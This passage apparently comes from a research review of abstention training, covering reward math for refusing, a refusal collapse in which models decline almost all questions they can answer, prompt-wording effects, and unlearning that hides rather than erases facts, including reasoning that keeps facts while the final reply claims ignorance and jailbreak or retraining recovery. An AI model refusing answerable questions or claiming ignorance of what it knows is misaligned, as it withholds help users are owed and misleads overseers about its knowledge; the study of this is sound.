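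Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tested this on models trained to predict their own accuracy. None of the models learned to abstain, so the results apply to abstention fine-tuning only by analogy. They gave ten open models multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, and defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it assigned to the right option. They then trained each model, together with a probe, to predict this probability before answering, and tested it on questions from topics not used in training.

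Before training, the confidence that models stated in words had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04, where 1 is a perfect match). After training, the correlation averaged 0.73. To find out what the predictions were based on, the team compared them with a second quantity, output consistency:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H = −Σ p log p is the entropy of the probabilities the model gives them. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts it all on one option. Suppose it gives one option a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88 whether the favoured option is right or wrong, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

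On medical questions, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues attribute this difference to distance from the training data, because their arithmetic topics resembled one another much more than their medical topics did. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their predictions again followed consistency. Predictions for individual test questions were also closer to true accuracy when the training data contained similar questions.

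The models therefore learned both kinds of sign. On questions close to the training data, their predictions reflected how often they had been right on that topic. A model that abstained on this basis could refuse a question it can answer because it usually fails on the topic. On questions further from the training data, the predictions reflected how firmly the model favoured one answer. A model that abstained on that basis would still answer most questions it knows, since a model that reliably gives the right answer is also consistent, but it would also give wrong answers that it produces consistently.

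This doesn't fit neatly with the counts from abstention training. Chen and colleagues found their largest losses on question sets not used in training, but models that relied on consistency when questions were unfamiliar should seldom refuse known questions from new sources. Either abstention fine-tuning teaches models to rely on a different sign, or a model's estimate carries over to new questions but its confidence threshold for refusing does not.

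### When a reward makes abstaining worthwhile

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem of outdated targets, because the scoring rule grades the answers the model gives at that moment. It also makes the intended boundary between answering and abstaining explicit. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −λ. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

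p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

This is above zero when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). TruthRL's rule is the case λ = 1, where the threshold is one half. With λ = 4, the threshold is 0.8. If the model gets a question right 70 percent of the time, answering it scores 0.4 points on average when λ = 1 and −0.5 when λ = 4.

Developers may have asked for a refusal through the reward, just as they may have through the labels in supervised training. At λ = 4, the reward can explain why a model refuses a question the starting model got right 70 percent of the time, but not one it got right 95 percent of the time. To count only unwanted refusals, a study has to treat a question as known only if the starting model's accuracy on it was above the reward's threshold for answering.

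Developers can also move the threshold by changing the reward for abstaining. If that reward is a and λ stays at 1, answering has the higher expected reward when p is greater than (1 + a)/2. Abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 give thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so a model that followed these thresholds should answer fewer questions as the reward rises. But when Zhang and colleagues retrained models by the TruthRL method with different abstention rewards, coverage barely changed.

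Coverage could stay about the same when the threshold moves simply because few questions lie between the thresholds. This would happen if the model got nearly every question right either almost always or almost never. That seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because in Gekhman and colleagues' tests of a different model, 40 percent of questions fell in the two middle grades, where the model was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

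### How refusing can spread from hard questions to easy ones

A mathematical explanation comes from Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They analysed reinforcement learning in which a model chooses whether to answer, and proved that training can drive it to refuse almost everything, including questions it should answer. The collapse requires three conditions:

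- Answering every question loses points on average, because the model's average chance of being right is below λ/(1 + λ).
- The model chooses through a confidence signal that all questions share and that has fixed upper and lower limits, so it can't adjust its willingness to answer one question without affecting others.
- Abstaining is an action the model takes during training, in place of an answer.

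If any one of these is missing, the collapse disappears from their mathematical model.

An example shows how the first two work together. Suppose λ = 4 and the model has a 25 percent chance of being right on 80 questions and a 95 percent chance on another 20. Answering everything earns an average of −2.05 points per question, refusing everything earns 0, and answering only the 20 easy questions earns 0.15. If training could adjust each question separately, the model would learn to answer only the easy ones. With a shared setting, the −2.2 from the hard questions outweighs the +0.15 from the easy ones, so training lowers the probability of answering on all of them.

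The model should then start answering the easy questions again, but by that stage the learning signal has faded. Let P be the probability that it answers a question, q its chance of being right if it does, and v = ln(P/(1 − P)) the setting that training adjusts. The average reward is P × m, where m = (1 + λ)q − λ, and the effect of a small change in v on that reward is

P(1 − P) × m

The factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 tries. A model that almost never answers gets almost no reward for answering, so it has little to learn from.

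Developers usually add a safeguard called a KL anchor, which penalises the model for moving away from the starting model's output probabilities. Its pull on v is

−β × P(1 − P) × (v − v₀)

Here β is the strength of the anchor and v₀ is the starting value of v. The anchor's pull contains the same factor as the reward signal, so the two fade together. The anchor also penalizes total refusal only slightly. If the starting model answered 88 percent of the time, the penalty is β × ln(1/0.12), or about 0.02 points per question at β = 0.01. In the example above, total refusal raises the reward by about 2 points per question. A penalty that measures the difference in the opposite direction (the reverse KL) would keep the model answering some of the time, but standard training doesn't use it.

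Che and colleagues also predict how fast the collapse happens. In the simplest version, every attempted answer loses D points on average. Once P is small, it shrinks at a rate of about D × P², which gives

1/P = 1/P₀ + D × t

where P₀ is the starting probability of answering and t is training time. Doubling the training time therefore roughly halves whatever answering is left. The proof for a shared signal gives nearly the same law, with logarithmic corrections. The average reward is −D × P, so it climbs towards zero as the model stops answering. A developer watching that curve would see steady improvement. In the example, the reward would rise from −2.05 to 0 without ever reaching the 0.15 that the model could have earned.

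The model can eventually recover, because it keeps slowly learning to distinguish easy questions from hard ones. The time this takes grows exponentially with the separation it needs between the two. The theory therefore predicts that the model will refuse nearly all questions for a long period, then start answering again if training continues long enough.

### How normalising rewards changes the threshold

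Many developers use a method called GRPO, which samples a group of replies to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dividing in this way can cancel the penalty that the developers chose.

Suppose seven of the eight replies in a group abstain, and λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 4. If the eighth reply is wrong, the rewards are −4 and seven zeros. Their average is −0.5 and their standard deviation is 1.32, so the wrong answer receives a normalised score of −2.65. If the eighth reply is correct, its reward of 1 becomes a normalised score of +2.65. Normalisation therefore gives the error the same weight as the correct answer, as though λ were 1.

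When a model rarely answers a question, training favours answering if the chance of being right is above one half, even though the rule sets the threshold at 0.8. For example, training encourages an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right, although that answer loses a full point on average under the original rule. Once such answers become common within a group, the designed penalty takes effect again and makes them less frequent. Che and colleagues calculate that the two effects balance at an answering probability on the order of one divided by the group size. How often the model answers these questions then depends on the group size and not on the penalty.

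If developers change the reward for abstaining, one answer among seven abstentions still scores −2.65 if it is wrong and +2.65 if it is correct, as long as the new reward stays between those for an error and a correct answer. TruthRL uses GRPO, so this may partly explain why its coverage barely responded to different abstention rewards. It can't be the full explanation, because the abstention reward cancels out exactly only for questions that the model nearly always refuses.

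The model learns nothing from a group of replies that all abstain, because their rewards are equal. If it answers once in 1,000 tries, 99.2 percent of groups of eight contain only abstentions. Some developers discard these groups and sample replacements. This makes each training step larger, but Che and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the reward's average effect per sampled reply, so it only uses more samples to reach the same collapse.

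TruthRL reduces errors without collapsing. Che and colleagues give two possible explanations: it uses λ = 1, where normalisation leaves the threshold at one half, and its training questions may not meet the first of their three conditions. Zhang and colleagues' figures make the second explanation doubtful for their own runs. In five of their nine settings, the starting model got most test questions wrong, so answering everything would have lost points at λ = 1, yet coverage stayed at about 20 percent or more. The models may have avoided collapse because their confidence signal isn't bounded in the way the theory assumes. In Che and colleagues' analysis, models with an unbounded signal avoid the collapse.

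### A collapse on questions the model could still answer

Che and colleagues also trained real models to abstain. Their main experiment, which bears on whether refused answers survive, used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They built a training set that met their first condition, with 80 percent hard questions, which the model got right 15 to 35 percent of the time, and 20 percent easy ones, which it got right at least 90 percent of the time. The threshold for answering was 0.818, which corresponds to λ = 4.5. They did not divide rewards by the group's standard deviation, so that step can't have caused the result.

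Every reply had to begin with one of two symbols, meaning "answer" or "refuse", and a refusal ended the reply. The team could therefore read the exact probability of answering from the model's output. They tracked it on 500 easy questions kept out of training. In all three runs, the median probability fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002.

To check whether the trained model could still solve the questions, the team forced it to start its reply with the symbol for answering, then let it finish. They did this 256 times for each question at several points during training. The average share of correct answers stayed between 94 and 97 percent.

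They also tested each question separately. A question passed only if its 256 replies gave 95 percent confidence that the model's true success rate was above 0.818, which takes roughly 86 percent correct. At step 10, when the model had already almost stopped answering, 498, 486 and 495 of the 500 questions passed in the three runs, and 461, 433 and 432 passed at every check throughout training. These are suppressed answers as defined earlier, because the test took away the option to refuse but didn't supply the answer. Che and colleagues report no results for never-known questions, but lucky guesses couldn't produce 94 percent accuracy on open-ended trivia. Average accuracy fell from 96.7 to 93.9 percent between the last two checks, so a few answers may have become less reliable.

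A second set of runs used the same questions and the same random choices but removed the reward signal from the hard questions. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every check, so the earlier refusals on easy questions had come from the reward on hard ones. Zhu and colleagues had proposed this kind of spillover for supervised training. Measured by the size of the weight changes each would cause, the reward signal was zero and the anchor's pull was below 0.0000000002 at the end of the collapsed runs. The reward signal in the comparison run was 108.

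Che and colleagues ran the larger Qwen2.5-7B only once. When the prompt let it abstain, this model answered only 51 percent of the questions it could answer, compared with 91 percent without that option. It was already cautious, whereas the 1.5B model had answered almost everything. It still collapsed by step 10, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. The comparison run, which left out the hard questions' reward signal, started from the same point and rose to 93 percent within ten steps.

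Between steps 6,310 and 7,943, the 7B model left the plateau and began answering again. Its median probability of answering the easy questions reached 1.0, but the average reached only 0.65, so it still often refused a sizeable minority of them. This late recovery matches the theory's prediction and suggests that thousands of steps of near-total refusal had not erased most of the answers. However, a single run can't show how often this happens, and none of the three 1.5B runs recovered within 8,000 steps.

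The experiment shows that abstention training can hide many answers without erasing them, but the team designed the training set to trigger the collapse. They also tested only one family of models and a fixed symbol for refusing. A model that refuses in its own words uses many of the same weights for refusing and answering, and the theory doesn't cover how changing one behavior would affect the other.

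### Training confidence instead of refusals

The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to take abstention out of training altogether. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its score is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α is the weight on being correct. If the chance of being right is q, a small increase in c changes the average score by 2(q − c), so the best report is c = q. This signal can't fade in the way the earlier one did, because the model never stops answering.

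The weight α has to be above 1. Without the first term, a model that is right 30 percent of the time and reports 30 percent confidence averages 0.79. If it got every answer wrong and reported a confidence of 0, it would score 1, so training would reward it for getting worse at hard questions. With α = 2, the value used in the experiments, the model averages 1.39 when it is right 30 percent of the time and still scores 1 when it is always wrong, so training rewards it for answering correctly.

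After training, developers use selective answering, where the model answers only if its reported confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). Zhang and colleagues follow the same principle when they combine accuracy training with a filter.

In a simulation where the best possible policy answered 46.9 percent of questions, a model trained with abstention as an action answered none, while one trained to report its confidence answered 44.2 percent. The second method also worked on real models, though less completely. Coverage for the 1.5B model rose from 47 percent to between 78 and 81 percent over three runs with the same mix of easy and hard questions, and accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent. A single run of the 7B model reached 98 percent coverage and 94 percent accuracy.

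The reported confidence came from a probe on the model's activations, and the team did not test whether a model could learn to state it in words. The filter's accuracy is also limited by the accuracy of that confidence. If Yax and colleagues' results carry over, confidence on questions unlike the training data will mostly reflect how firmly the model favours one answer, so the filter will let through the wrong answers the model gives most consistently.

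## Asking again: resampling, rewording and forced answers

When a model trained to say "I don't know" declines a question it used to answer, a researcher can repeat the prompt, reword it or force the model to answer. If the model then gives the right answer, the answer was still in the model, unless it made a lucky guess or the new prompt contained a hint.

### Repeating the same prompt

Language models usually pick each word with some randomness, so a question that gets a refusal once may get an answer the next time. Suppose a model abstains on a question with probability a, and each sample is independent of the others. The chance that n samples include at least one attempt to answer is

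1 − aⁿ

| How often the model abstains | Chance of an attempt in 20 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance of an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 29 |
| 99% | 18% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2% | about 3,000 |
| 99.998% | 0.04% | about 150,000 |

The last row matches Che and colleagues' collapsed 1.5B model, which could still answer most of the easy questions it refused. Anyone who only repeated those questions would probably have given up long before the model attempted an answer. Twenty refusals in a row may therefore show only that a model has a strong tendency to refuse.

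Counting the questions that ever get a right answer doesn't solve this, because the count depends on the same habit. If q is the share of attempts that are right, the chance of at least one right answer in n samples is

1 − (1 − (1 − a)q)ⁿ

Counting how often repeated samples include a right answer can make a model seem to know an answer it never learned better than one it knows well. If the model knows the answer to a question well (q = 0.95) but refuses 99.9 percent of the time, twenty samples will include a right answer about 2 percent of the time. If it never knew the answer to another question, but refuses only 90 percent of the time and 5 percent of its guesses are right, twenty samples will include a right answer about 10 percent of the time.

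Accuracy among attempts puts the two questions in the right order, at 95 percent for the first and 5 percent for the second, however often the model refuses. Some questions, such as which continent a country is in, have few plausible answers, so a model can guess correctly. The never-known questions show how much of the accuracy could be luck.

This measure has two weaknesses too. Twenty samples of each of 500 questions would yield about 1,000 attempts from a model that abstains 90 percent of the time, but only about 10 from one that abstains 99.9 percent of the time. Those attempts would also come mostly from the questions on which the model is least likely to abstain, which may be the ones it is most likely to get right. Forcing an answer to every question avoids both problems.

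### Removing the option to refuse

The strictest way to force an answer is to write the start of the model's reply, as Che and colleagues did with their symbol for answering. A prompt can also tell the model never to abstain, though it may still do so. If the question is multiple-choice, the researcher can remove "Unknown" from the options.

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three deployed models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) on lists of answers with and without an option to abstain. The study comp
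ares two prompts given to the same models, not one model before and after abstention fine-tuning, so the models had the same knowledge under both prompts.

Most of the tests used logic problems, in which the model reads some facts and decides whether a conclusion is true or false. The problems came from FLD, a computer-generated set with proofs of up to 20 steps, and FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary language. The team used 500 problems from each set, half with true conclusions and half with false ones. The table gives percentages.

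| Model and problems | Correct, two options | Correct, "Unknown" added | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9 | 23.2 | 69.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5 | 54.1 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0 | 75.4 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2 | 72.0 | 22.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0 | 79.2 | 15.4 |

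On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose "Unknown" for 34.5 percent of the problems. The share of wrong answers fell from about 21 to 6 percent. If no answer switched between right and wrong, about 57 percent of the "Unknown" replies replaced a right answer. Refusing at random would have replaced a right answer 79 percent of the time, so the models were more likely to refuse problems they would have got wrong. On extra problems where "Unknown" was the correct answer, they chose it 85.1 percent of the time.

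Small changes to the "Unknown" option had little effect on the abstention rate. Moving it to another place in the list changed the rate by at most 4.1 points, and replacing "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" had no significant effect. Even when the third option was a random word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", abstention stayed within 6.2 points of its earlier level. In one reply, the model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

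Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option triggers the refusals, whatever word it contains. But their prompts allow another explanation, because the instruction above the options still asked whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined". Only the third option's label changed. A model that judged a problem undetermined would have had to choose the third option, "Cerulean".

To see whether the models could solve the problems they had refused, the team asked them again without the third option. The models got 66.1 percent right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged from 52.5 to 83.4 percent across the six combinations of model and problem set. GPT-5.4-nano on FLD had the lowest accuracy, which was no better than chance, and that combination supplied about a third of all the refused problems.

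### Correcting for lucky guesses

A model that has to choose between two options will get half of its blind guesses right, so 66.1 percent correct doesn't mean that it knew 66.1 percent of the answers. Let α be the share of refused questions to which the model knows the answer. Suppose it always answers those correctly and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy when forced to answer is then

P = α + (1 − α)/2

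Solving for α gives

α = 2P − 1

With P = 0.661, α is about 0.32, so the models knew the answers to roughly a third of the problems they had refused. The estimate ranges from 5 to 67 percent across the six combinations.

With k options, a blind guess is right one time in k, and the formula becomes

α = (kP − 1)/(k − 1)

The same 66.1 percent accuracy on four-option questions would give α = 0.55, because luck explains less of it. An open question has no fixed number of options, so the chance of a lucky guess has to come from the never-known questions. If the model gets a share g of those right when forced to answer, then

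α = (P − g)/(1 − g)

In the first section's first example, 60 percent of refused answers are recovered, against 5 percent of answers the model never knew, so α is 58 percent. In the second example, the rates are 6 and 5 percent, so α is about 1 percent.

Ling and colleagues call their 32 percent a strict lower bound, but it is one only if the models' guesses are no better than chance. A model that can rule out some possibilities without knowing the answer will guess better than that. If its guesses were right 60 percent of the time, the same result would mean that it knew only 15 percent of the answers. The formula can also give too low a figure, because a model that holds a false belief will do worse than chance on that question, and a model that knows an answer may still get it wrong when forced to respond.

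Logic problems make lucky guesses especially likely. If the only options are "True" and "False", a model that finds no proof can choose "False" and often be right. Ling and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.4-nano had to decide whether Jack is an iPhone. When "Uncertain" was also an option, the model chose it, reasoning that nothing in the premises made Jack an iPhone. Without that option it chose "False", which was correct, but the reasoning it had given doesn't rule out that Jack is an iPhone. Half of all the problems were false, but the share may have been higher among those the models refused.

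Besides removing an option, the forced-answer prompt included the model's earlier reply, instructions to pay more attention and avoid mistakes, and a statement that the problem could be reasoned out. Some of the recovered answers may therefore come from a more careful second attempt. The prompt also told the model that "undetermined" was wrong, which rules out one of the three possible verdicts. Forbidding "I don't know" on a question about a capital city reveals nothing about the answer, so the same test is less confounded for factual questions.

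The effect was much smaller on questions that rely more on stored knowledge. When the team added "Unknown" to four-option questions on science, medicine, general subjects and logical reasoning, average accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, and the models chose that option at most 7.4 percent of the time. The 32 percent estimate therefore shows that models can refuse logic problems they could solve, but it isn't a good guide to how many facts a model withholds.

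The models tested may also differ from the public versions. A partner company ran them on its own computers, and Ling and colleagues warn that this made the models perform very differently.

The team repeated the three-option prompt three more times on the refused problems. The models answered "Unknown" all three times on about two thirds of them. If each repeat had been an independent draw at the average abstention rate for that model and problem set, they would have done so on only 8.2 percent. Refusals were therefore concentrated on particular problems, so an average abstention rate isn't enough to plan a resampling test.

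Three repeats are too few to show whether the models would keep refusing those problems. If every refused problem had an 87 percent chance of being refused again each time, about two thirds would be refused in all three repeats, and 20 samples would include at least one attempt on 94 percent of the refused problems. The three repeats would look the same if the models always refused two thirds of these problems and never refused the others again, but then 20 samples would include attempts on only one third.

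Ling and colleagues also asked the models why they had refused. In at least 94.6 percent of cases, the explanation attributed the refusal to the problem rather than to the model's ability, although all of these problems had answers. A model's explanation is therefore a poor substitute for making it answer.

### What the reasoning and the layers showed

The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option, so the reasoning might have contained an answer even when the final reply was "Unknown". To check, the team used a separate classifier, which classifies whether one text supports or contradicts another, to label each piece of reasoning as pointing to true, false or neither.

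Over all the problems, the classifier missed the correct verdict in 34.4 percent of the reasoning written with two options and 37.0 percent of the reasoning written with three. This 2.6-point rise is much smaller than the 19.8-point fall in accuracy, and Ling and colleagues take it as a sign that the models still reach the right answer and then override it.

The refused problems don't support this. On those, 40.6 percent of the reasoning pointed to the correct verdict and 37.4 percent to the opposite one. When the reasoning pointed to either verdict, it was right 52.0 percent of the time, which is no better than chance, as noted in the paper's appendix. On the same problems with only two options, it was right 58.2 percent of the time. The extra option seems to have made the reasoning itself worse.

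One of the published examples shows how that could happen. With two options, GPT-5.4-nano worked through a five-step proof and correctly answered "True". With three options, it looked for a single fact that would settle the question, found none and chose "Unknown". On that problem, the model stopped looking before it reached the conclusion, rather than reaching it and withholding it.

The team also used the logit lens on Olmo-3-7B, an open model, to find the layers where refusal becomes more likely. They compared the probability of "UNKNOWN" with that of the two real verdicts at every layer, under both prompts. In the last 8 of 33 layers, adding the option multiplied the odds of "UNKNOWN" by about a million in a version that had learned to follow instructions from written examples, by about 110 in the version without that training, and by about 2 in a version trained by reinforcement learning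 alone.

Much of that rise may come from the two-option prompt, which never mentions "UNKNOWN" and tells the model to reply with one of two other words. A model that follows instructions closely should therefore give "UNKNOWN" almost no probability. The measurement also tracks the word for refusing rather than the right verdict, so it can't show that the middle layers held the answer. At the last layer, refused problems looked much like problems the model answered incorrectly.

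### Rewording the prompt on factual questions

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) gives better evidence about stored facts. Its main comparison used 12 model versions from four open families, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. These had ordinary instruction training, so this comparison doesn't test abstention fine-tuning either. Each version got the same 500 short questions from TriviaQA and PopQA under several prompts. All but one prompt told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below 75 percent.

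| Wording | Average abstention rate |
|---|---|
| Threshold rule, plus a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| Instruction to answer only if more than 75% sure | 10% |
| Threshold rule in its standard wording | 20% |
| Same rule, expressed as points lost for errors | 24% |
| Same rule, with the points for each kind of reply spelled out | 35% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
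| Threshold rule, plus an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" | 91% |

The weights were the same in every row, so a before-and-after study that also changes its prompt can badly misjudge the effect of training.

The threshold itself hardly mattered. With the "I abstain" wording, raising it from 50 to 90 percent should have increased abstention but instead lowered it by less than one point. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, also found that wording matters. Under a prompt written for GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3 27B rarely abstained until the stated threshold reached 80 percent. The team then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them the model abstained more than 80 percent of the time at a threshold of 100 percent.

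Moon also ran a forced-answer test on the same factual questions, using a prompt that told the models never to abstain. Olmo 3 7B had refused 483 of the 500 questions under the "I abstain" wording with a 50 percent threshold. When told to answer, it got 32 percent of those right, or about 155. The questions were open-ended, so blind guessing should explain much less of this than it would with two options. But we can't say how much it explains without comparing the result to questions whose answers the model never knew.

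Refusing some of those 155 questions may have been sensible, because the model couldn't reliably identify which of its answers were right. But the models did have some information about this. Moon asked each model whether its forced answer was true and converted the reply into a probability using questions with known results. A filter then kept only answers with a probability above 50 percent. Averaged over the 12 versions, it kept 46 percent of the answers, and 71 percent of those were right. Under the "I abstain" wording, the models answered only 7 percent of the questions and got 82 percent of those right. The filter therefore gave about 33 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with about 6 under the "I abstain" wording.

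### Models trained to claim ignorance

In machine unlearning, developers train a model to behave as if it had never seen certain data. One common method fine-tunes the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about that data. The training formula is much like the one for supervised abstention training, but developers choose the questions by subject, and the model knows the answers. If the model later gives those answers, the training didn't erase them.

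Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) studied this in *R-TOFU* using a reasoning model, which writes out its thoughts before replying. They first trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, with a written chain of reasoning for each pair. Because the authors don't exist, the model could only have learned about them from this training. The researchers then trained it to forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the material.

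In the simplest version, they replaced only the final answer with "I don't know" and excluded the reasoning from the training signal. They scored forgetting from 0, where the output still matches the original, to 1, where nothing is left. When the model had to forget 1 percent of the material, it scored 0.92 for its final answers but only 0.08 for its reasoning. It had learned to say "I don't know" at the end of reasoning that still contained much of the information. When it had to forget more, the score for reasoning fell below 0.01. Each score combines three measures so that one low value pulls down the total, so a score near 0 doesn't mean that the reasoning was almost identical to the original.

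The reasoning changed more when the team trained on it as well as the answer. Replacing both with "I don't know" raised the reasoning's score to 0.41. Replacing the reasoning with a plausible chain of thought that ends in uncertainty raised it to 0.53. Some information still remained, which shows that a model can learn to produce uncertain reasoning about a fact it retains. A reasoning trace that expresses uncertainty is therefore weak evidence that the fact is missing.

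Abstention fine-tuning can also leave the reasoning unsupervised. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with TruthRL, the grading program received only the final answer, so the reward would not have stopped a model from working out the right answer in its reasoning and then replying "I don't know". Reading the reasoning before those refusals would be an easy way to look for suppressed answers.

Yoon and colleagues also changed how the model produced its replies. In one setting, they left the reasoning block empty, so the model had to answer at once. In another, they filled the block with a short remark that it could answer without much thought. After four passes through the training data, the model trained to say "I don't know" in both places seemed to have forgotten everything under normal conditions. When the team cut its reasoning short, its replies again overlapped heavily with the forgotten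 answers.

The refusal therefore seems to have depended on the model going through its usual reasoning first. But the overlap score only measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the reply, and the original model scored 0.40 on these questions before it had learned anything about the invented authors. That score is the baseline here, in place of never-known questions, so only overlap above 0.40 is evidence that the model kept the facts. The experiment also tested only one model, on facts it had learned shortly before, which may be easier or harder to hide than facts from its original training.

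### Models trained to abstain

Moon ran a more direct test by training Olmo 3 7B to abstain on factual questions. The training adjusted a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged. It used 2,276 TriviaQA questions, each with four prompts. If the prompt gave no rule or said never to abstain, the target was always the model's own answer. If it gave a threshold of 50 or 90 percent, the target was an answer when the model's estimated chance of being right was above that threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise.

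The trained model refused far too often. With a threshold of 75 percent, which it hadn't seen in training, it answered only 1 percent of the test questions. It refused 94 to 95 percent of the questions that the starting model had an estimated chance above 75 percent of answering correctly.

Moon then put the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question. The model answered 93 to 94 percent of the questions, even though the rule about abstaining was still there. A second version, trained with four thresholds instead of two, adjusted its answer rate to the threshold much more sensibly, but the same sentence again raised that rate, from 5 to 93 percent. Part of what the model had learned was a response to the exact form of the prompt.

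A higher answer rate doesn't prove that the answers are right. When the prompt told the model never to abstain, the trained model's accuracy was 1.5 points higher than the starting model's, averaged over three training runs. Some individual facts may have been lost while other answers improved, but overall accuracy did not fall. Most of the correct answers that the model didn't give at the 75 percent threshold must therefore have been suppressed rather than lost.

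This result agrees with the forced-answer test by Che and colleagues, although the two experiments used different models and different kinds of training. Both also made it unusually easy to switch refusal off. Che and colleagues' model chose between two fixed symbols, while Moon's was trained to answer every training question under the same "never abstain" instruction that the test used. That training may have kept the model from forgetting the facts, as well as teaching it when to answer.

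Other attempts to control an abstaining model through its prompt have been less successful. Moon describes earlier work in which a model trained by reinforcement learning with the threshold in its prompt remained insensitive to that threshold, and other work in which a model trained with varying penalties responded only weakly to the stated penalty. Moon's own model answered 32 to 42 percent of questions when the prompt expressed the rule as points lost for errors, and it didn't answer fewer as the penalty grew. Asking it to be brief changed its behaviour far more than changing the penalty did.

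A model may ignore an instruction about thresholds and still know the facts, so such failures don't mean that the answers are gone. Zhang and colleagues came close to testing this when they added a confidence filter to models trained with TruthRL, but the filter could only remove more answers and left the models' existing refusals unchanged. They could have required an answer to each refused question and compared the results with those for never-known questions. That would have shown how often the model still knew the answer in the 16 percent of abstentions that replaced a correct one.

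Ordinary abstention fine-tuning is a harder case than Moon's. Cheng and colleagues' recipe doesn't use a second prompt to train the model to keep answering the questions marked for refusal, so the model may learn to refuse them under any wording.

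## Brief retraining: how quickly withheld answers return

A model can refuse a question however it is worded and still hold the answer. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports an example from machine unlearning, in which the training lowered the probability of the correct text but didn't teach refusal. It cut an open model, Yi-6B, from a score of 78.9 on the targeted material to zero. Jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's training) raised the score only to 0.03, but further training raised it to 78.2.

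Recovery after brief retraining is evidence of a stored answer only if the retraining didn't supply that answer, so a relearning test uses questions about items left out of the retraining.

### How a careless test teaches the answers

Suppose a model refuses to answer 1,000 questions. If a researcher trains it on the answers to all 1,000 and then asks the questions again, it will get most of them right whether or not it had forgotten the answers.

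In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), researchers taught Llama 2 facts about invented authors, then suppressed some of those facts with several unlearning methods, one of which trained the model to say "I don't know". They then fine-tuned each model on the suppressed questions with their correct answers. The replies of the model trained to say "I don't know" quickly came to resemble the reference answers again. The design suits the researchers' aim of testing how well each method resists someone who has the data. But it can't show which answers the model still held, because the retraining supplied all of them.

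For comparison, the experiment included a model that had never trained on the suppressed facts. It improved more slowly than the model trained to say "I don't know", which suggests that the latter had retained something that helped it relearn the facts. However, the researchers measured each model's gain from its own starting score, and "I don't know" shares almost no words with a reference answer. Attempting any answer would raise that score, as Yoon and colleagues' baseline of 0.40 suggests.

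Retraining data can also leak answers less obviously. For example, a model may infer Australia's capital from a statement that the country's parliament sits in Canberra. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, rule this out by requiring that training on the first group of facts not improve accuracy on the second group for a model that learned neither.

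They also give an exact definition of removal. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct year, θ the weights of the model that learned it and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. At zero, someone with full access to the weights could do no better than toss a coin. Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the held-out facts as a rough substitute.

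### What the test finds after unlearning

Deeb and Roger tested Llama 3 8B on facts from its original training, including the years of major twentieth-century events. They applied three unlearning methods, none of which taught the model to say "I don't know". One lowered the probability of the correct text, one disrupted the model's activations and one trained it on wrong answers. They then retrained the model on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 others. Their measure was

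recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every method, as long as the unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 percent. Lucky guesses account for some of this, because the questions were multiple-choice. If the original model scored 80 percent, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of 70.4 percent. Subtracting 25 points from both scores to account for guessing among four options lowers the rate to about 83 percent, so the model would still have retained most of the answers.

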